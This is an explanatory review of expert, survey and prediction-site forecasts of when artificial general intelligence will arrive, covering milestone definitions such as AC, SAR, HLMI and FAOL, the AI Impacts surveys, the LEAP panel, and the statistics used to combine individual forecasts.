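# Expert forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and what their disagreement means for policy

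## What does it mean to forecast AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies publish dates for its arrival, and at the end of 2026 those dates differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation to arrive in 2050. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a December 2024 survey of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply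 than people by 2042, but they gave the automation of every occupation the same chance only by 2098.

People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. The first question to ask about any timeline is "time until what?", as the blogger Zvi puts it in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Each of the four dates above is for a different milestone.

### The milestones

Seven milestones recur in the forecasts of 2025 and 2026. Three come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. Two come from the AI Impacts surveys and one from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The remaining one comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The table lists the milestones roughly from least to most demanding.

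| Milestone | Test | Physical work? | Cost limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human team without AI | No | No |
| Metaculus's "general AI" | One system meets four conditions: conversation, robotics, expert knowledge and programming | One assembly task | No |
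| LEAP's AGI (2026) | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks | No | At most five times the human cost |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
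| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |

AC and SAR are both defined by what a company would choose. Under the AC definition in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), human engineers can still be useful when the milestone arrives, as long as they are worth less to the company than the AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes AC more strictly, as AI that replaces a project's whole coding staff. SAR adds what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Neither milestone requires AI to be good at law or accounting. They matter because AI that does AI research might quickly produce AI that meets the milestones further down the table,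 a process called an intelligence explosion.

The Metaculus test is hard to classify as strict or lax. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, lists four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to unmask it, and assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on a broad set of expert questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. A "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can do all this would settle the question, even without a demonstration. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice charity, finds the test too strict in some ways and too lax in others. It argues that the model car could delay the date because robotics lags behind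 the rest of AI, but that a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of them requires long stretches of independent work or new scientific ideas.

LEAP's definition is closer to what an employer would care about. It compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025 and counts only commercially available systems, which excludes models a company keeps for its own use. But the institute asks its panelists when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, which could be well after it first does. TED-AI sets a higher human standard, that of top experts, but drops the price limit and doesn't require the system to be commercially available.

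HLMI and FAOL are the most demanding of the seven because they include physical work. FAOL should come no later than HLMI, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL is last in the table only because researchers expect it to arrive last, 56 years after HLMI in the latest survey. The survey team cannot fully explain this gap.

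Because the tests differ, one person can consistently hold three different dates. In December 2025 Lifland gave even odds to AC by mid-2032. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gave January 2035 as his even-odds date for TED-AI. Both dates are for when AI will be able to do the work, not when it will be doing it. The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts the two separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. To allow for diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, he gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing even half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to. Someone who shared both men's views could say 2032 for coding, 2035 for expert-level work and the 2040s for AI doing half of knowledge-work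 jobs.

A consistent forecaster cannot give a harder milestone a higher probability than an easier one by the same year. Anyone who gives TED-AI a 40% chance by 2030 must give AC at least 40%, because a system that matches top experts at virtually everything can also code.

### The claim that AGI already exists

The online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can carry out a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This is much less demanding than a definition that covers "every" task or "virtually all" tasks, and it sets no limit on cost. A respondent could therefore say that AGI exists and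 still expect TED-AI to be years away.

Even with a shared definition, respondents disagreed. Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years, 19.4% in three to five, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Just over half (52.4%) said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and mixes specialists from many subfields, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but they show that researchers can disagree about the present state of AI as well as its future.

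Company executives have made similar remarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article. No one can check such a remark without a stated test for AGI.

### A date is one point on a curve

A complete forecast spreads probability over all the years in which the milestone might arrive. If T is the arrival year, the cumulative probability for a year t is

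F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%. The 10th percentile is the year in which it reaches 10%, and the 90th percentile the year in which it reaches 90%. F can never fall as the years go by, but it may level off below 100%, since the milestone may never arrive at all.

Alexander's curve gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Subtracting each figure from the next gives a 25% chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2034, and another 25% between 2035 and 2045. The remaining 25% covers all later years and the possibility that it never arrives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so a headline could accurately cite either year.

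Most of these curves are lopsided. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, but the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median. If progress continues on trend, the milestone comes soon, but something could block progress, and nobody knows for how long. The single most likely year, the mode, comes before the median on a curve of this shape.

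The difference between mode and median has caused confusion in news coverage of AGI forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published that April, set out a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The group chose 2027 because it was its modal year, but members' median forecasts for AGI were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. When the group released a new model that December, several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new model's output and reported that the group had pushed back its forecast. Kokotajlo's median had moved, but from 2028 to December 2030, and the group objected that it had never been confident of any particular year.

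Giving a forecast as a single year can also obscure agreement. Lifland and colleagues think SAR will likely arrive in 2027, while Zvi puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Their medians therefore fall on opposite sides of the start of 2028, even though their probabilities may differ by only a few points.

In surveys, "median" also means the middle answer in a group. The 2042 figure for HLMI is a group's answer to when the chance reaches 50%, and it doesn't show how widely individual answers vary. 80,000 Hours notes that in the 2023 survey, some researchers named a year in the near future and others a date hundreds of years away. AI Impacts gives some respondents a probability and asks for the year (fixed probabilities), and gives others a year and asks for the probability (fixed years). Both methods should produce the same curve, but the wording changes the results considerably.

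### Forecasts with an "if"

Many published dates depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat the date. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If companies or governments deliberately slow AI development substantially, the forecast no longer applies, so missing that date would not count against it. The 2023 survey's figures assume that science continues without disruption, which excludes wars and other catastrophes as well as bans.

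LEAP's condition works differently, and it changes the headline number. The institute first asked for the probability that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. The median expert said 80%. It then asked *when*, supposing that this happens, and the answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the plain probability for a year, multiply the two:

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

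So the experts who "say 2050" give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by then. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people, but the unconditional median is clearly later than 2050.

A conditional forecast also differs from a claim about cause and effect, a distinction Alexander draws in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Suppose governments would slow AI down only if AGI already looked close. Then futures with a slowdown would mostly be futures with fast progress, and AGI might arrive earlier in them, on average, than in futures without one, even though the slowdown delayed it. Anyone who wants to know how a policy would change the arrival date has to ask about that effect directly.

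### Near, far, and who is forecasting

Three labels help to sort forecasts by their median dates. A months timeline puts the milestone less than about two years away, a years timeline about two to ten years away, and a decades timeline further off. As of December 2026, SAR in 2027 is a months timeline, Alexander's 2034 is a years timeline, and LEAP's 2050 and the researchers' 2042 are decades timelines. A single forecast can give some probability to all three ranges, as Lifland's AC curve did when he published it.

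The people who forecast AGI differ in their information, incentives and prior beliefs, and their dates vary widely. Leaders of AI companies tend to give the shortest timelines. They see the next generation of systems before outsiders do, but they also need to raise money, and people who doubt that AGI is near seldom end up running a company that is trying to build it.

Modelers, such as the AI Futures Project, use equations for how AI improves to project its future progress. The project's model starts from the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The group says that only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, and its members adjust the result by judgment afterwards. Lifland's version gave a median of late 2030 for AC, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to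 allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within months or a few years. It is unclear whether that skill carries over to forecasting an unprecedented technology decades ahead, and many of them know little about AI. Metaculus pools forecasts from a larger, less selective crowd that seems to lean towards AI enthusiasts. These categories overlap. Lifland, for example, was a leader of Samotsvety, a noted team of superforecasters, before he became a modeler.

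That leaves AI researchers at large, including academics with no stake in any company's product. They understand the technology, and there are enough of them to survey thousands. Selection may still skew the sample towards people who are optimistic about their own field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. 80,000 Hours also notes that publishing a good paper on one kind of algorithm is a different skill from judging where the whole field is going.

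## What do AI researchers say when surveyed?

Computer scientists have polled one another about human-level AI since at least 1972, when the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 of them. Several later polls covered only the attendees of a single conference. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 people who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe these results before presenting their own poll, the forerunner of the much larger surveys that people cite today.

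### The forerunner

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, then both at the University of Oxford, sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked by what year the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts later used the same term for a much harder standard, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the two sets of dates are not directly comparable.

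| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

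The overall medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Attendees of the AGI conferences strongly influenced the 2040 figure. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies and mostly wanted the field to return to general intelligence. The other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later. The 2075 figure excludes the 28 people who answered "never", about one in six, and would be later if they were counted.

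The *mean* answer for a 50% chance was 2081, 41 years after the median. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean far more than early answers could lower it. Anyone who combines such forecasts faces the same problem.

People who reject the idea of HLMI may also not bother to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The pair emailed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from two of the groups to press them to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it later. Three answers are too few to show whether non-response skewed the results.

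### The four AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, sends its survey to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues, whereas earlier surveys used hand-picked groups. It drew on the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2016 and 2022, and added four more venues from 2023. The questions have barely changed. The table gives the year in which the group's combined forecast reaches 50%.

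| Survey | People | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 | Over 60 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved the date to 2060, and both dates are cited. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers from the 2016 survey of 50 years to a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), 100 years to a 50% chance and 200 years to a 90% chance.

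The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shortened by roughly the six years that had passed. Then the date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey in the fall, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the obvious explanation is that researchers were reacting to these systems. The four extra venues don't account for the change, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that they had no notable effect on opinion.

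Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers' forecasts for when AI will be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and their forecasts for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Their forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, changed much less. Across the 32 such questions asked in both years, the 50% dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 moved later. The forecasts for every task and every occupation seem to depend more on a general impression of how fast the field is moving than on estimates for individual tasks.

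AI Impacts ran the newest survey in December 2024 and published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people responded (10%), and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 18 years, down from 45 in the 2016 survey.

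The same people gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% the year before. 34% wanted AI to develop faster than now over the next five years, 34% wanted it to develop slower and 29% wanted the same speed. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

These answers are two years old, so they don't reflect any of the progress of 2025 or 2026. The two previous surveys show how far the date can move in a single year. A repeat today would probably give an earlier date for HLMI, but nobody can say how much earlier. The Cybernews poll that Playtech reported is more recent, but its sample is too small and its definition of AGI too easy to meet to update the AI Impacts figures.

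### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts gets from individual answers to a headline year in four steps.

1. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and fill in the number of years. The other half receive the years (10, 20 and 40 years from now for HLMI) and fill in the probabilities.
2. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve F to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and rise towards 100%. Two numbers fix the exact shape, and AI Impacts chooses the pair that makes the total squared error, Σ(pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², as small as possible. Here pᵢ is the probability that the person attached to year tᵢ.
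3. For every year, it averages the heights of all the curves: F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
4. It reads off the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

The third step matters most. In a survey with two respondents, one might put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90% and the other at 10%. The mean is 50%, so the headline would be that experts give HLMI even odds by 2040, though neither respondent believes this. If a third respondent also says 10%, the mean falls to 37% but the median falls to 10%, so the choice between mean and median can make a large difference.

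Averaging years instead of probabilities would be worse. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for when FAOL would have a 50% chance was about 780,000 years from now, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The median was 70 years. Probabilities must be between 0% and 100%, which limits how much one extreme answer can shift the average.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out a drawback of that limit. The average can barely change even when one expert thinks the event ten times less likely. For example, the average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds changes much more, from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But many respondents give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer makes this method useless.

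The curve fitting also distorts some individual answers. Each person gave three answers, but a gamma curve can usually pass exactly through only two points, so it often misses one. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. One person put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. The squared-error formula allows such misses because it penalizes a five-point error near 99% no more than one near 50%. When Adamczewski refitted the data with curves that match all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed, so the bad fits don't explain the headline dates.

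### The spread behind the average

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, which AI Impacts hosts on its website, makes two larger changes. It pools the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, on the grounds that the two questions are nearly equivalent, and it uses the median of the individual curves instead of the mean. The table compares the results.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
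|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for FAOL is the reanalysis's figure. AI Impacts published 2116.)

A majority of respondents are close to certain that full automation will be possible by 2500, but a sizable minority give it very little chance. Those low estimates keep the mean below 80% until 2843. The median doesn't depend on how extreme they are.

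Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it largely because it gives the same result whether one combines the years or the probabilities. Adamczewski is also only moderately confident about pooling the two questions, so 2073 should not be treated as the corrected answer. But the exercise does show that defensible choices by the analyst can move the 50% date by a quarter of a century with no change in the survey answers.

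Adamczewski is much more confident in another recommendation, to show how widely individuals disagree. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. On FAOL alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so the example of the two experts fairly describes how researchers answer the FAOL question. Answers on HLMI are also very spread out, but they don't form two clusters in the same way.

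The charts in the AI Impacts papers can obscure how much researchers disagree. They show a narrow band around the average curve, which a casual reader could mistake for the range of expert opinion. The band shows only how precisely the sample estimates the average, so it narrows as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

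Researchers may underestimate how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them in 2023 how far their views on the timing of high-level machine intelligence differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Some of the 44% will have been right, since some forecasts do fall near the middle.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Some of the spread comes from the wording of the question. In 2023, researchers asked for a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while those asked for a probability for each year gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. AI Impacts had assigned them to the two versions at random, so the groups should have held the same views on average. The published date of 2047 combines the first group's 2040 with the second group's 2057.

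The effect persists when the question is more concrete than one about HLMI, which is a vague and unfamiliar idea. AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over the job of a retail salesperson. Among respondents asked for a probability, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Among those asked for a year, about 85% thought the chance would reach 50% by then or sooner.

AI Impacts doesn't know which version produces better forecasts and gives them equal weight. That seems reasonable, but it means that a forecast of "24 years" relies on answers that a change of wording can double. Grace's *FAQ* (2025), which defends the survey's methods, lists this kind of inconsistency as the first weakness. Grace adds that individual predictions vary so much that most must be fairly inaccurate, though the group's combined forecast could still be good.

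The trend in the forecasts is more trustworthy than the dates themselves. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the roughly 37 years the whole group gave in 2022. Both HLMI and FAOL have moved earlier in each survey since then. Any effect of the wording on the dates is present in every round, so it can't easily explain a steady movement in one direction.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

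The difference between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, at 56 years in the latest survey, down from 104 years in 2022. It has narrowed mainly because both dates have moved closer to the present. FAOL has stayed about four times as far from each survey date as HLMI: 142 years against 38 in 2022, 93 against 24 in 2023, and 74 against 18 in 2024. AI Impacts puts the two questions to different random groups, so few if any individuals contradict themselves, but the two groups cannot both be right if the questions mean what they appear to mean.

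*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists several possible causes without choosing between them, and readers can roughly check some of them against the published figures.

One is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question might be allowing for wars and other catastrophes. Suppose that this is the whole difference. The 2023 group gave HLMI slightly more than a 50% chance by 2051 if nothing disrupts science, and gave FAOL 20% by the same year. To get from one to the other,

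P(no disruption) × 0.50 ≈ 0.20, so P(no disruption) ≈ 0.40.

For the condition to explain the gap, researchers would have to think it more likely than not that a catastrophe will derail science by mid-century. Some may think so, but the group as a whole is unlikely to, so the condition probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Another possibility is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", though the survey contains some evidence against this. AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. If they had been thinking of physical work, we would expect many of them to name plumbers and electricians. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the natural and social sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom do work with their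 hands, came third with 56.

That request may be part of the explanation. Before they reach the FAOL question, respondents estimate automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then have to think of a job that will be automated later than nearly all others. Doing this is likely to make them give a late date for "all occupations". Respondents who get the HLMI question don't answer these preliminary questions first. AI Impacts could measure the effect by dropping them for a random half of the FAOL group.

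Respondents may also take "full automation of labor" to mean that machines have actually replaced all workers, and add decades for the technology to spread. Both questions include an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, but the phrase "automation of labor" makes that instruction easier to forget.

A contributor to *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that the HLMI date is too early because people read "task" as a self-contained piece of work. On this reading, machines could beat people at every task and still be unable to do the parts of a job that nobody would call a task, such as deciding what needs doing. Another answer from the 2023 survey fits this explanation well. Respondents expected machines to do *every* task within 24 years but to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of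 the Millennium Prize problems, so they can't have been taking "every" literally.

The last three explanations are compatible and could plausibly account for most of the gap together. If they do, the HLMI date is closer to a forecast of AI that is excellent at well-defined work, and the FAOL date is closer to a forecast of AI that leaves nothing for people to do. Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and the rest gave neither.

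### Who answers, and who is missing

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey, and in 2024 about 10% did. When Grace published *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, one commenter objected that such a low response rate could mean serious bias. Researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the email, and they would have answered differently.

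Grace replies in the *FAQ* partly by comparing the survey's response rate with those of other surveys. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. This comparison fairly answers the charge that the survey is unusually bad, but a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a biased sample.

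Grace's other evidence is stronger. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered payment (the *FAQ* mentions $50) to attract people with no special interest in it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction didn't come up until the third. The most telling evidence comes from the respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Enthusiasm or alarm can't have drawn many of them to the survey, yet they gave the same median risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else.

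Nearly all of this concerns the answers about *risk*. The dates could still be biased, because a person could find the subject exciting and expect HLMI soon without fearing it. The evidence on dates is thinner, and it suggests that the sample's forecasts are slightly too late. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part, so a balanced sample would have given a somewhat earlier date. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited, so their low response rate can't have moved the results much.

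The most important missing group is the staff of the leading AI companies. AI Impacts finds people through their publications, and these companies now publish less at the six venues. Portfolio reports that the survey team agrees that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented and that the sample doesn't represent the whole industry.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at universities and others at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that AI which automates AI research would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure this difference across the field, and a researcher can doubt an explosion without expecting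 HLMI to arrive late. Still, people who expect an explosion have a reason to expect the harder milestones sooner, so the survey's dates would probably be earlier if it covered the companies better.

Including more company staff in the survey might not make its forecasts much earlier. Suppose they made up an extra tenth of the sample, and all of them gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2042. The combined probability for that year would rise from 50% to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%, which would bring the 50% date forward only slightly. A survey of the whole field counts each researcher equally, however much they know about the most advanced systems. Readers who think company staff know something important about unreleased models will have to look at what those staff say separately and decide how far to discount it for their stake in the outcome.

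## What do forecasting panels and prediction sites say?

AI Impacts questions a new sample of researchers in each survey, so its headline date can change even if no researcher's view has. A forecasting panel avoids this problem by questioning the same people each time. Prediction sites let users revise their forecasts at any time, and small forecasting teams publish updates when their members meet or when news seems to warrant one. Forecasts from these groups differ even more than the survey results do. The dates by which they see a 50% chance of AGI, or of something stronger, range from about 2028 to the late 2050s.

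### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. More than half of the "experts" in LEAP's headlines therefore work on economics or policy. Only 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

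Each month the Forecasting Research Institute sends the panel a survey on one theme, such as robotics or scientific discovery. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey on catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. For most numerical questions, panelists give a range as well as a best guess. When the institute asked what share of US work hours AI would assist in 2030, the median expert's middle estimate was 18% and the low estimate (the 25th percentile) was 9%, meaning a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. Panelists also explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

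Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. The institute reweights the public's answers to match the US population. The public usually expects less progress than the experts do. In a forecast about work hours, for example, the public's figure was 10% and the experts' was 18%. In 2025 the superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed they tended to expect slightly less progress.

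Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. This is some evidence that the AI Impacts results would not change much if more people from industry took part. But 20 people from the leading companies are too few to rule out a moderate difference between them and everyone else.

### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

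The institute asked for AGI dates in LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050, and both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The last column of the table multiplies the experts' conditional chances by that 80%:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
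|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The institute did not publish the third row. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80), which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those two points gives 2057 or 2058. Using 90% instead of 80% moves the date to about 2053, and using 70% moves it to about 2063. For the superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

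Multiplying group medians reliably gives the right answer only if the experts who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest, and so on down the list, so that the same person is in the middle on both questions. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 90% and 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, so their product is 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 50%, 72% and 6%, so the true median is 50%. In practice, experts who think AGI more likely probably also expect it sooner, since both answers depend on how hard they think it is to build. That makes the late 2050s a reasonable estimate, though only the individual answers could confirm it.

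The institute's summary also defines AGI in two ways. The main text gives the detailed test, with its 90th-percentile standard and cost limit. A footnote describes a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote's definition sets a higher human standard, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. The 2050 figure most likely refers to the detailed test, which appears next to the results and has thresholds that a panel could apply.

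The wave 8 results contain a trend for a question related to AGI, though not for AGI itself. In mid-2025 and again in wave 8, panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which fits with their AGI date now being slightly earlier than the experts'.

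In wave 8 the experts gave a 35% chance, on average, that AI will reach at least level 9 by 2040, well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 in the table. Some of the difference arises because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians. The rest may come from experts who expect AI to transform society before it can beat strong professionals in every occupation.

### Who decides that AGI exists?

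No agreed measurement of AGI exists, so the institute settles its forecasting question by letting a majority of its own panel decide. This avoids arguments over a badly chosen test, such as one that requires an AI to assemble a model car. But panelists then have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, and expects economists and policy specialists to take five years to accept it, should answer 2040. The rule also assumes that a panel will still exist decades after the last planned survey.

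An earlier question of this kind led to a public correction. In LEAP's first wave, the institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cancer cures by itself. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was closest to reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it reported the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress, rather than of the share of panelists who would choose that scenario.

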